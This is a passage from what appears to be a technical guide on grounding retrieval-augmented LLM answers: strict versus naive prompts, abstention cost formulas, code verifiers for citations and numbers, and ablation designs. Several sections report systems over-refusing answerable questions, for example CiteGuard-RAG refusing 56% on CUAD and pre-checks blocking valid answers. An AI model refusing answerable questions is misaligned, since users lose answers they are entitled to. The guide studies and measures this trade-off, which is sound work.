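The last two passages lead to the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues gave six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters these passages, both alone and together with the correct passage. The models had to reply with a single letter and could not reason first.

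The original prompt contained only the question, the passages and the answer options. It was close to a naive prompt, except that the options included a way to abstain. The *context-faithful* prompt told the models to use only evidence about the exact entity, time, population and conditions in the question. It also told them not to correct the evidence from their own knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the applicable evidence was missing or conflicting.

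The next table gives the outcomes in percent, averaged over the models, with the original prompt first. The first row covers all 959 questions. The other rows cover only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage, so a wrong answer there shows the influence of the passages.

| Passages supplied | Right answer | Misleading answer | Other wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
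| Correct | 98.7 → 91.3 | 0.6 → 3.1 | 0.6 → 4.8 | 0.2 → 0.8 |
| Out-of-scope | 56.8 → 7.0 | 29.3 → 15.1 | 1.7 → 0.1 | 12.2 → 77.9 |
| False | 17.9 → 13.9 | 75.4 → 69.4 | 0.3 → 3.5 | 6.4 → 13.2 |
| Correct and out-of-scope | 98.8 → 93.8 | 0.9 → 1.9 | 0.2 → 2.3 | 0.0 → 2.0 |
| Correct and false | 77.1 → 42.3 | 21.0 → 12.6 | 0.2 → 0.7 | 1.7 → 44.5 |

When the only evidence was out of scope, the instruction raised abstention from 12% to 78%, as intended, and the models chose the misleading answer about half as often. OLMo-2-13B changed little, still choosing the misleading answer 62.6% of the time, down from 72.8%, while the average for the other five models fell from 20.6% to 5.5%.

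Correct answers also fell from 57% to 7%, but these had come from the models' memory, which the context-faithful prompt told them not to use.

The first row is more worrying because the models had all the information they needed to answer. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, but abstention rose by only 0.6, so over-refusal explains very little of the loss. Most of it came from wrong answers. In 4.8% of cases, the models picked one of two options that appeared nowhere in the passage.

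Two models account for most of the lost accuracy. With the correct passage and the context-faithful prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 77.9% and Qwen3-14B 81.3%, while the other four averaged 97.1%. The published counts show that Qwen3-8B had earlier answered 387 questions correctly both from memory and with the correct passage. It still got 368 of these right (95%), but only 379 of the other 572 (66%). For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 96% and 68%. The instruction thus reduced accuracy most on questions where the models depended on the passage. Wang and colleagues do not explain why, but having to choose a letter without reasoning may have made a longer set of rules harder to apply.

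The models also had trouble recognizing out-of-scope evidence. When Wang and colleagues separately asked whether the out-of-scope passage applied to the question, the models correctly answered no only 62.4% of the time, even though the passage stated its date, place or entity. Even when a model classified the passage correctly, it chose the misleading answer 20.3% of the time with the original prompt. An instruction to ignore figures for another year therefore depends on a skill that small models only partly have.

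Adding the correct passage helped far more than the instruction did. With the original prompt, it cut the rate of misleading answers from 29.2% to 0.9% on nearly the same questions. If a system often gives figures for the wrong year, its developer should first check whether the search finds the right passage.

### When the document is wrong

As in Setiawan's test, a model that follows its instructions will repeat a false passage that nothing contradicts. If the only passage gives Nebraska's minimum wage in 1997 as $5.15, the context-faithful prompt requires that answer, but Wang and colleagues score it as an error. The instruction changed little here because, without it, the models already chose the false answer 75% of the time, and at least 98% of the time on the minimum-wage questions.

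When the correct and false passages appeared together, the models were supposed to abstain because the passages conflicted. They did so 44.5% of the time on average, ranging from 7% for Qwen3-32B to 99% for Gemma-3-12B. The instruction cut correct answers by 35 points and wrong answers by 8. Pairing the insufficiency clause with a separate rule on conflicts would at least have the model give both figures, so that the user could look into the conflict.

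The order of the passages also mattered. With the original prompt, the models chose the false answer in 38.1% of cases when the false passage came first and in 3.9% when the correct passage came first. A search engine usually puts the closest match first, whether or not it is true.

An instruction can also increase the harm from false documents. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict and a soft rule on 15 models and three sets of questions. The strict rule made the documents "the primary source of truth" and told the model to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft rule told it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents contradicted well-known facts. The researchers changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer, and counted how often a model that had been right without documents adopted that answer.

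Models adopted the false answer more often under the strict rule than under the soft one, by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on average across the three sets. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted it 20.3% of the time under the strict rule and 8.3% under the soft one. With unaltered documents, average accuracy on TriviaQA under the two rules was within half a point for each of the three groups of models, so the strict rule had no visible benefit there to offset the harm.

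The difference seems to persist when the rules are reworded. Zhou and colleagues rewrote both rules twice and tested the new versions on two models, and the difference stayed between 7.8 and 11.6 points. In a separate test of 500 questions on two small models, the strict rule again increased the harm. That test did not show that the rule helped the models correct their own errors when the documents were right.

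The "strict" instruction here differs from the one in the Balzac quizzes because it requires the model to trust the documents more and doesn't mention abstaining. Real prompts often combine the two, since a developer who forbids outside knowledge usually also asks the model to admit when the documents fall short. Forbidding outside knowledge is sensible for a company's private records, where a model can't have better information than the company does, but it is riskier for passages from an open web search. One compromise, which neither study tested, is to let the model answer from the documents and flag a suspected error in a separate note, so that its own knowledge never silently replaces the source.

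### Fewer answers from a browsing agent

In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to find their own evidence by operating a web browser from screenshots. The agents attempted 70 English and 150 Korean tasks, such as recommending a course or a piece of furniture. A completed task counted as a *grounded success* only if the agent had seen all the required evidence and its main claims did not go beyond that evidence.

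They ran an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash with three system prompts. The first had no rule on evidence, the second forbade the agent to use internal knowledge, and the third added examples of evidence-based browsing. The published rates correspond to these counts for the two languages together:

| System prompt | Tasks completed, of 220 | Grounded successes | Completed without full grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
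| No rule | 183 | 107 | 76 |
| No internal knowledge | 139 | 96 | 43 |
| No internal knowledge, with examples | 120 | 82 | 38 |

Each addition lowered the number of grounded successes in both languages. Nam and colleagues conclude that prompt constraints alone do not improve grounding. That is true of the totals, but the grounded share of completed tasks rose from 58% to 69% with the ban on internal knowledge. The ban removed 33 answers that lacked full support and 11 that had it. Adding the examples was worse, removing 14 more grounded successes and only 5 more answers without full support.

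### Working out how strict to be

Whether such trades are worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, when

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (*c* = 1), the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. With *c* = 4 that chance must be above 80%, and with *c* = 9 above 90%. A help desk for a video game might reasonably use a value near 1, while a team copying figures into a regulatory filing would want a much higher one.

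The rule scores every abstention at zero, although a good one has some value. If an abstention is worth *a* points, the threshold becomes (*a* + *c*) ÷ (1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, an abstention that names the missing document and is worth 0.2 points raises the threshold from 50% to 60%. One that only wastes the user's time and is worth −0.2 points lowers it to 40%.

A model does not reliably know *p* for each question, but a developer can apply the same costs to a choice between two prompts. The choice then depends on the share of questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. Call this share *u*. Let *L* be the drop in right answers on answerable questions when the developer switches to the strict prompt, and *G* the drop in invented answers on unanswerable ones. If all the lost answers become refusals, the strict prompt loses *L*(1 − *u*) points per question and gains *cGu*. It breaks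 even when these are equal:

*u* = *L* ÷ (*L* + *cG*).

For ChatGPT-5-mini at full context, the strict prompt lowered the score on stated facts from 89% to 72%, so *L* = 0.17. It raised faithfulness from 73% to 90%, which means invented answers fell from 27% to 10%, so *G* is also 0.17. Because *L* and *G* are equal, they cancel, and the strict prompt breaks even when the share of unanswerable questions is *u* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*). That share is 50% if *c* is 1 and 20% if *c* is 4.

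The table gives a numerical check of this for 1,000 questions with *c* = 4. It leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, which are assumed to be the same for both prompts.

| Unanswerable questions | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 801 right, 27 invented: 801 − 108 = 693 | 648 right, 10 invented: 648 − 40 = 608 |
| 200 | 712 right, 54 invented: 712 − 216 = 496 | 576 right, 20 invented: 576 − 80 = 496 |
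| 400 | 534 right, 108 invented: 534 − 432 = 102 | 432 right, 40 invented: 432 − 160 = 272 |

The strict prompt is easier to justify for shorter texts. Averaged over all ten lengths, ChatGPT-5-mini's *L* is 0.061 and its *G* is 0.157, so the break-even share falls to 28% for *c* = 1 and 9% for *c* = 4.

The result depends heavily on what replaces the lost answers. When the models in the minimum-wage study had the correct passage, they mostly replaced lost answers with wrong ones. If ChatGPT-5-mini had done the same at full context, each lost answer would lower the score by 1 + *c* points instead of 1, and the break-even share would rise to 67% for *c* = 1 and 56% for *c* = 4.

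The assumption can also understate the benefit of the strict prompt. With the standard prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini missed 11% of the stated facts. If those were all wrong answers and the strict rule turned them into refusals as well, the break-even share would drop to 26% for *c* = 1. With *c* = 4, the strict prompt would be better even if every question were answerable. A developer using the formula therefore needs separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because accuracy alone doesn't show which case applies.

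A strict prompt is worth using if the harm of a wrong answer, relative to the benefit of a right one, exceeds a threshold: the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided. When Wang and colleagues supplied only out-of-scope evidence, the context-faithful prompt reduced right answers by 49.9 points and wrong ones by 15.8. The threshold is therefore about 3.1, even counting answers from memory as right. With the correct and false passages together, it is about 4.4. With the correct passage alone, the prompt produced fewer right answers and more wrong ones, so it would not be worth using however harmful wrong answers were.

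To estimate *u*, a developer can take a sample of real questions and have someone check whether the passages supplied with each one contain the answer. Checking the whole collection instead would underestimate *u*, because the model also can't answer a question when the search misses the right document. Improving the search therefore lowers *u*, and a strict instruction that was worthwhile before the improvement may do more harm than good afterward.

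## Checking in code what a prompt can only ask for

If code can test a rule, a program can enforce it by checking the answer before the user sees it, whereas a prompt can only ask the model to follow it.

### Which rules a program can test

| Requirement | Who or what can test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The cited passage exists. | Code looks up the label. | The passage may not support the claim. |
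| The quote is verbatim. | Code searches the passage for the words. | The quote may leave out a condition. |
| The number matches the source. | Code compares it with a stored value. | The sentence may misdescribe the number. |
| The calculation is correct. | Code redoes it from stored values. | The formula may be the wrong one. |
| The passage supports the claim. | A person or a model judges. | The judge may be wrong. |
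| The passages are relevant and sufficient. | A person or a model judges. | The judge may be wrong. |

Code is better than a model at comparing numbers. If the correct figure is 46.8, a program rejects 46.9 as readily as 469. Aarnes and Setty found weaknesses in how claim-verification models handle altered figures, and they recommend using such models only to support human decisions.

Tests in code also miss some errors. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tried such a test on software that recommends credit cards and has a language model explain the choice. The model returns its explanation with a list of claims, stating the evidence, names and numbers each one uses. A program then checks that the evidence exists, the names are on an approved list, each number appears in the data, and each type of claim cites the right type of evidence. For example, a comparison of two cards has to cite the record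 of which card won the spending category being compared.

The program rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Not all of the rejected claims were false, because the program compared numbers as text and rejected some correct ones over formatting, treating 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different. It also never checked numbers that the model put in the explanation but left off the list. A developer can avoid both problems by comparing numerical values and extracting the numbers from the sentences.

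### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a method from the World Bank for checking numbers just before the user sees them:

1. A retrieval program supplies the data as *claims*. Each claim has an identifier, a value and a unit, and records what the value measures, for which entity and for which period.
2. The prompt tells the model to wrap every number it takes from the data in a tag with the claim's identifier.
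3. A verifier in the software that displays the answer looks up the identifier and compares the tagged number with the stored value.
4. A *policy* determines what counts as a match. It can require an exact match, or allow rounding to a set number of decimal places or another way of writing the scale, such as "K" for thousands. It can also allow a small deviation if the answer includes a word such as "about".
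5. The software marks a number as verified only if it passes. A number that fails gets a warning, and a number without a tag, called *bare*, gets no mark.

The verifier is outside the model, so the model cannot mark a number as verified by typing a tick. However, the matching policy has to suit the data. In Solatorio's example, the World Bank's database gives economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. The exact-match policy gives a warning here, even though the rounding is sensible.

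The utility's report gives three claims: R24 (2024 revenue of $41.2 million), R25 (2025 revenue of $46.8 million) and S24 (310 staff in 2024). The table shows how the verifier would treat several answers.

| Answer | Tag on the number | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 was $46.8 million. | R25 | Exact | Verified |
| Revenue in 2025 was $47 million. | R25 | Exact | Warning |
| Revenue in 2025 was $47 million. | R25 | Nearest million | Verified |
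| Revenue in 2025 was $47.3 million. | R25 | Nearest million | Verified |
| Revenue in 2025 was $41.2 million. | R24 | Exact | Verified |
| Revenue grew by 13.6%. | None | Any | Bare |

Two wrong answers pass. One of them, $47.3 million, passes because Solatorio's rounding rule rounds both the answer and the stored value, $46.8 million, to $47 million before comparing them. Rounding only the stored value and requiring the answer to equal the result would fix this.

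The figure of $41.2 million passes because the verifier compares it with the claim the model tagged and doesn't check the words around it. The number matches R24, but the sentence gives the wrong year. A reader could notice this by opening the details behind the mark. To catch it automatically, a program would also have to compare the year in the sentence with the year in the claim.

The growth figure is correct but gets no mark because no claim contains it. Solatorio leaves such derived values to future work. For now, a developer can have a program calculate growth from R24 and R25 and store the result, 13.592…%, as another claim. With rounding to one decimal place, the verifier would then accept 13.6% and reject 12.0%. This works only for calculations the developer has anticipated.

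The method also needs structured data. If a developer uses another program to extract claims from a PDF, the method can mark that program's errors as verified. The method also depends on the model using the tags, and Solatorio doesn't report how often it does.

The World Bank offers code for the protocol in JavaScript, TypeScript and Python, and includes it as an option in its *Data AI Chatbot*. It tells readers to treat any unmarked number with caution.

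### Checking calculated figures

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks calculated figures against American company filings, which include the main figures in a machine-readable format called XBRL. A language model reads the question and proposes the figures and formula needed to answer it. A program then finds each figure by what it measures, its period and its unit. The formula must come from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, never from the answer under test. A solver then checks whether the answer is within half a unit of the last reported digit.

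If the utility's data were in this format, the calculated growth would be 13.592% and the tolerance for a percentage with one decimal place would be 0.05 points. The solver would accept 13.6% and reject 12.0%. For the invented 2025 staff figure of 352, the program would find no matching fact and abstain.

On 600 questions answered by Qwen3-30B, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while an LLM judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. This test suited VeriFin, because Hall and colleagues built the questions from calculations declared in the filings, which VeriFin also uses as a source of formulas. But VeriFin also accepted no answers known to be wrong on selected questions from two other datasets. The language model could still misread the question, and the solver would then correctly check the wrong calculation.

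### Making every marked quote verbatim

A program can check a quote after the model has written it, or prevent the model from misquoting as it writes. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) prevents misquoting by restricting decoding. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket, which marks the start of a quote. The software then allows only tokens that continue an exact run of text in one of the passages, or a closing bracket to end the quote.

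At each step the model gives every token *v* a score *l*(*v*), which the software converts into a probability. Inside a quote, the software replaces the scores with

*l*′(*v*) = *l*(*v*) if *v* is an allowed token, and −∞ otherwise.

A score of −∞ gives a probability of zero. Suppose the model has opened a quote from the utility's report and written "Revenue in". It can continue with "2024" or "2025", because both continuations appear in the report, but not with "2026". If it generates "2025", the only figure it can quote is $46.8 million. If it generates "2024" when the question is about 2025, the quote will be accurate but won't answer the question.

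The next table compares this restriction with a prompt that only asks for quotes in brackets. Each cell gives averages over four datasets, with the prompt-only result first. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of the whole answer matches a reference answer, and serves here as a rough measure of fluency.

| Model | Quotes that are verbatim | Quotes identical to the reference quote | ROUGE-L | Seconds per answer |
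|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% → 100.0% | 20.1% → 21.4% | 0.447 → 0.445 | 1.3 → 2.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 63.9% → 98.5% | 24.1% → 28.4% | 0.435 → 0.444 | 1.6 → 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.1% → 100.0% | 32.8% → 32.6% | 0.472 → 0.461 | 1.3 → 2.9 |

The restriction nearly eliminated misquotation. On the dataset where prompting worked worst, it raised the share of Mistral Nemo's quotes that were verbatim from 37.1% to 99.2%. The few remaining errors seem to occur when the model produces the bracket and the first letter of the quote as a single token, which the software does not recognize as the start of a quote.

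The models became only slightly better, if at all, at choosing the right text to quote. Fluency hardly changed on average, and the largest drop in ROUGE-L on any dataset was 0.035. The main drawback was that the restriction slowed the models down. When the prompt contained five passages instead of one, answers took more than four seconds with the restriction and less than one second without it.

The method also requires control over decoding, which developers have when they run an open-weight model themselves but often lack with a commercial API. Without that control, the practical alternative is to search for each quote after generation.

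### Accepting, regenerating or refusing an answer

*CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each answer before delivering it. If the search finds too little evidence, the system refuses to answer. Otherwise, the model drafts an answer and a program checks every sentence. If a sentence fails, the model gets a list of the errors and one more attempt. If that also fails, the system refuses to answer.

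On 150 questions about American housing law, 98.3% of the system's answers were correct and supported by evidence. With the check turned off, the figure fell to 8.7%, and the share of valid citations fell from 98.3% to 12.3%. Barua and colleagues conclude that the check is the main safeguard against unsupported answers.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with another reported result. With the check on, the system regenerated only 0.9% of the answers, so nearly all the first drafts had already passed, and removing the check should have changed few answers. Turning it off must also have changed something else, perhaps the prompt or the scoring, so the 90-point drop does not measure the effect of the check.

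The check is also lenient. A sentence passes if its citation is valid and either 10% of its words appear in the cited passage or its similarity in meaning to the passage scores at least 0.40. The false claim "The company had a staff of 310 in 2025 (P3)" passes easily because the passage contains eight of its nine words, all except "2025".

Results were weaker on two other datasets, PrivacyQA, which asks about privacy policies, and CUAD, which asks for particular clauses in contracts.

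| | Housing law | PrivacyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Valid citations | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Answers with supporting evidence | 98.3% | 81.3% | 36.0% |
| Correct answers | 98.3% | 68.5% | 54.0% |
| Answerable questions refused | 1.8% | 18.7% | 56.0% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 3.6% | 23.5% | 8.0% |

Citation validity, which code can test with certainty, was at least 98.3% on all three datasets, while measures that require judgement got worse outside housing law. On CUAD, the search always found the relevant text, yet the system refused more than half of the answerable questions. Part of the drop in correct answers comes from the datasets. PrivacyQA's reference answers are long policy passages, so a short correct answer can score poorly, and CUAD's task is closer to extracting text than to answering questions.

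### Testing for sufficient evidence before the model answers

A system can also test the passages before it calls the model. Chen and colleagues built a small program, RINSE, that does this by combining three scores. The first measures whether the passages cover each part of the question, and the second measures whether any passage contains a likely answer. The third comes from a small language model that processes the passages together. RINSE typically takes 36.5 milliseconds per question.

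In the first test, on pairs of sufficient and insufficient evidence, RINSE gave the sufficient side the higher score 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a GPT-6 model asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient. Guessing would score 50%. The comparison somewhat understates the larger model's ability, because it gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which often tied, and each tie counted as half a correct answer.

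Chen and colleagues then placed RINSE in front of their 12 small models, whose prompt already asked them to say when the evidence was insufficient. On average, the share of questions the models answered fell from 0.636 to 0.511 when the evidence was insufficient, and from 0.861 to 0.783 when it was sufficient.

RINSE thus blocked about 20% of the answers that the models should not have given and 9% of those that they could have given. Suppose every blocked answer to an answerable question was correct, and a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. By the rule for strict prompts, RINSE then helps overall when more than 38% of questions are unanswerable. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the threshold falls to 13%. The check is more useful if a failure triggers another search, because a false alarm then only adds a delay.

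### Training the model to judge the evidence

Another option is to train the model itself to make this judgement. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, did so with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training favours those that score highest. They removed the supporting passages from half of the training examples and scored answers in stages:

1. An answer in the required format earns 0.5 points. Any other answer earns nothing.
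2. Correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient earns another point. A wrong judgement ends the scoring.
3. If the evidence is sufficient, the answer earns further points for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer.

On questions about research papers, training raised Qwen3-4B's score on unanswerable questions from 42.2% to 74.9% and lowered its score on answerable ones from 78.8% to 74.3%. This trade-off is better than RINSE's, but the models and questions were different, and Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once.

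The effect of training also depended on how the model behaved beforehand. On a set of general-knowledge questions, an untrained Llama model declined 89.2% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 27.4% of the answerable ones correctly. After training, it answered 88.9% of the answerable questions correctly but declined 44.6% of the unanswerable ones.

A trained model may not follow the insufficiency clause either. When the model classifies the evidence as insufficient, GRACE lets it answer from memory with a disclaimer and counts this as a success in scoring. A developer who wants the model to stop after reporting insufficient evidence would have to change both the training prompt and the reward.

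Chen and colleagues object that training a model to abstain only changes that model, so a developer has to repeat the training after each update and often cannot apply it to a commercial model. They also argue that it teaches a model to recognize what it knows instead of what the passages contain. The second objection applies less to GRACE, which directly rewards the model's judgement about the evidence and gives no points for answers from memory.

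### Repairing a faulty answer

When a check finds an unsupported claim in an otherwise good answer, the system can delete it, replace it with text from the source, or have a model rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared these three methods on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. A language model checked each claim against the source, and the system repaired those that failed.

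In one case, an answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the 15 years but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while replacement and rewriting kept the 15 years. Replacement could also go wrong, as when the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu.

The table gives the results according to one of three LLM judges, Llama 3.1 70B.

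| Repair | Claims kept | Answers judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order but disagreed widely about the size of the benefit. Deletion reduced the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to one judge and by 4 according to another. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether readers found the repaired answers useful.

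Many of the repairs were unnecessary. The checker caught 86% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, but the annotators had marked only 40% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers in which the annotators had found no fault.

Returning the errors to the model can also make it remove good content. In Gupta's test, one round reduced Sonnet's failed claims from 985 to 841, but its passing claims also fell, from about 1,070 to 1,000. The program kept whichever version had fewer failures, which favours shorter answers. A second round brought no clear improvement.

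### An order of checks for a working system

It makes sense to check the evidence first, then run the tests in code, and only then judge whether the evidence supports the answer. The tests are fast and repeatable, and the judge doesn't have to read answers that fail them.

| Step | Check | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model or scorer judges whether the passages are sufficient. | Search again. If the new passages also fall short, answer the part they cover or abstain, and name what is missing. |
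| 2 | Code checks that every claim has a citation and every label exists. | Return the errors to the model for one new attempt. |
| 3 | Code searches for each quote in the cited passage. | Correct differences in spacing or punctuation. Otherwise, ask for a new attempt. |
| 4 | Code compares each number with the stored value, unit, period and subject. | Ask for a new attempt. If the number fails again, remove the claim. |
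| 5 | Code redoes each calculation with an approved formula. | Replace the result with the program's own. If no formula applies, mark the figure as unverified. |
| 6 | A model judges whether the cited text supports the whole claim. | Delete the claim, or send it to a person if an error would be costly. |
| 7 | A model judges whether the remaining text still answers the question. | Withhold the answer and show the passages instead. |

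The program should combine the retries in steps 2 to 4 into one, with all the errors listed together. It should rerun the tests after any edit, because a rewritten sentence can contain a new error. Whether step 1 is worthwhile depends on how many questions lack sufficient evidence, so a developer should measure that before letting that step block answers.

The message to the user should also depend on which check failed. When CiteGuard-RAG rejects an answer twice, it replies that the document does not contain sufficient information, even if the only fault was a bad citation. A user who reads that might look for another document when the answer is in the one they have. After a failure in steps 2 to 7, "The system could not verify an answer" would be more accurate.

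## Setting up a fair comparison with a naive prompt

After writing the clauses, a developer still has to find out whether they improve a particular model's answers on particular documents. The obvious test is to run the naive and constrained prompts on the same questions, changing only the instructions.

### Keeping everything but the instructions fixed

1. Use one dated version of the model throughout. A name without a date may refer to a newer model by the second run.
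2. Save the passages and send them in the same order with both prompts. Two live searches may return different text.
3. Use the same decoding settings, including the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and the limit on answer length.
4. Ask for the same output format. Plain text works for both prompts, since a program can find labels such as (P2) afterward.
5. Change only the clauses, and have a program list every difference between the two prompt files.
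6. Mix the two prompts when generating and grading answers, so that a change in the model service or the grader affects both.

Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*. They kept the model, settings, output format and 300 accident reports fixed, and changed only the worked examples in the prompt.

The limit on answer length is easy to overlook, but a low one may cut off only the constrained prompt's answers, because citations and calculations make them longer. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) first ran a model with a limit of 700 tokens before training and 900 after it, then reran the untrained model at 900 to make the comparison fair.

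They also checked a hash of each prompt, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. One prompt asked for a verdict on a contract with supporting quotations and brief reasoning, and the other asked for only the verdict. Apart from the output instructions, the prompts differed by one paragraph about evidence. The untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, was right 74.7% of the time with the first prompt and 75.3% with the second, so asking for evidence made almost no difference to its accuracy.

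### Choosing the questions

The test needs both questions that a good model should answer and questions it should not. The table uses the invented utility's report, and P4 is the press release that gives a different revenue figure for 2025.

| Kind of question | Example | Passages | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | What was revenue in 2025? | P1 to P3 | $46.8 million |
| Derivation | By how much did revenue grow from 2024 to 2025? | P1 to P3 | 13.6% |
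| Unanswerable | What was profit in 2025? | P1 to P3 | Abstain |
| Out-of-scope | How many staff were there in 2025? | P1 to P3 | Abstain, because the only staff figure is for 2024 |
| Conflicting | What was revenue in 2025? | P1 to P4 | Give both figures and report the conflict |

Derivation questions are the most likely to expose over-refusal, since no passage states the answer. Including equal numbers of each kind of question makes weaknesses easier to find, but the developer should weight the results by how often each kind occurs in practice before choosing a prompt.

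In two of *EviScope*'s four evidence conditions, Deswal asked the same question with and without its supporting passage. This comparison shows whether the model responds to the evidence or to the style of the question. The evidence has to be removed completely. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant tested on the same questions with 49 source papers in its collection and with those papers removed. Its developers later found that a second search index still contained text from the papers, so some of the supposedly unanswerable questions may have had answers. Before each run, they now check that the papers are in one collection and not the other, and they switch off web access.

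Something has to replace the removed passage, because otherwise the model could just be reacting to a shorter prompt. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) used replacements with the same sentence structure and similar length. The next-best search results are a more realistic replacement, as they are in tests of the insufficiency clause.

The developer should also ask every question without documents. This *closed-book* run shows which questions the model can answer without them. The developer should keep those questions in the test but report their results separately. Zhou and colleagues used closed-book results to select questions for their test of false passages, but they kept every question when measuring accuracy on unaltered passages.

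### Eight prompts instead of two

Comparing one naive prompt with one constrained prompt measures only the combined effect of the three clauses. If wrong answers fall by a third, the insufficiency clause may have caused all the improvement while the number clause had no effect and the citation clause did some harm. Banerjee and colleagues' first tests had this problem because their citing prompt also banned outside knowledge.

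Switching each clause on and off separately gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts:

| Prompt | Citation clause | Number clause | Insufficiency clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Off | Off | Off |
| C | On | Off | Off |
| N | Off | On | Off |
| I | Off | Off | On |
| CN | On | On | Off |
| CI | On | Off | On |
| NI | Off | On | On |
| CNI (constrained) | On | On | On |

Four pairs of prompts differ only in the citation clause: naive and C, N and CN, I and CI, and NI and CNI. The average difference across these pairs is the effect of that clause. The same calculation gives the effects of the other two clauses.

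The eight prompts also show whether the clauses interfere with one another. Suppose the naive prompt handles 70% of questions correctly, C 69%, N 71% and I 78%. If the effects added up, the constrained prompt would score 70 − 1 + 1 + 8 = 78%. If it scored 73% instead, the 5-point shortfall would be an *interaction*, which testing each clause alone could not have predicted.

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, found interactions of this kind on 164 programming problems. They varied the output format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the request, with three versions of each, and ran all 27 combinations. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, prompts that combined all three constraints scored 3 to 12 points lower than the separate effects predicted. The GPT-4.1 models did not show this pattern, and the reasoning model o3-mini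 did better when it had to produce structured output. These are old models doing a different task, but the results are a good reason to test the full prompt as well as its parts.

The largest interaction, 12.2 points, equals 20 of the 164 problems. It combines five scores, each with its own sampling error, so estimating an interaction requires more questions than estimating a simple difference.

Each clause also needs more than one wording. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) tested five paraphrases of one prompt, which asked GPT-5 to infer a rule from examples and write it as a program. All five scored 100% on four tasks, but on the hardest task they ranged from 77.9% to 86.7%. A clause that appears to add 5 points in one wording may therefore add nothing in another. The paraphrases must ask for the same thing, as these do:

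| Clause | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | After each factual claim, give the label of the passage that supports it. | Place the label of the supporting passage directly after every factual claim. |
| Number | Copy each figure exactly as the passage gives it, with its unit, scale and year. | Reproduce figures unchanged, and keep the unit, scale and year with each one. |
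| Insufficiency | If the passages do not hold enough information to answer, say so and name what is missing. | When the passages fall short of an answer, state this and identify the missing information. |

A ninth prompt controls for length. The constrained prompt is longer than the naive one and usually produces longer answers, and either difference could affect the results. The control adds about as many words to the naive prompt as the three rules do, but doesn't mention sources, figures or missing information. For example, it might ask the model to read carefully, write in plain English, put the main point first and use about four sentences. If this prompt does as well as the constrained one, any improvement over the naive prompt isn't due to the three rules.

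With three wordings and 200 questions, nine prompts require 9 × 3 × 200 = 5,400 answers. A smaller design uses five prompts: the naive one, the constrained one, and three versions of the constrained one with a clause removed. It can miss the effect of two clauses that do the same job, because removing only one of them changes nothing. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also removed one part of a prompt at a time, and counted how many of five sampled answers changed. In one arithmetic problem, removing the rule on units changed all five. This count shows that a rule affects the answers, but not whether it improves them.

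*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) runs every combination of components and estimates their effects by regression, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of clauses grows. *TCARD* (2026) instead screened 15 components, three at a time, using only 21 of the 455 possible combinations on the same 200 maths problems.

No published study seems to have switched the citation, number and insufficiency clauses on and off separately. The closest is *Optimizing LLM Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Pipelines in the Financial Domain* (Zhao, Bhathena and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine prompts on six models with banking questions. All nine specified what to return if the model found no answer, so the study cannot show the effect of an insufficiency clause. Three required the model to report numbers unchanged, but these were also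 the longest prompts and added other rules.

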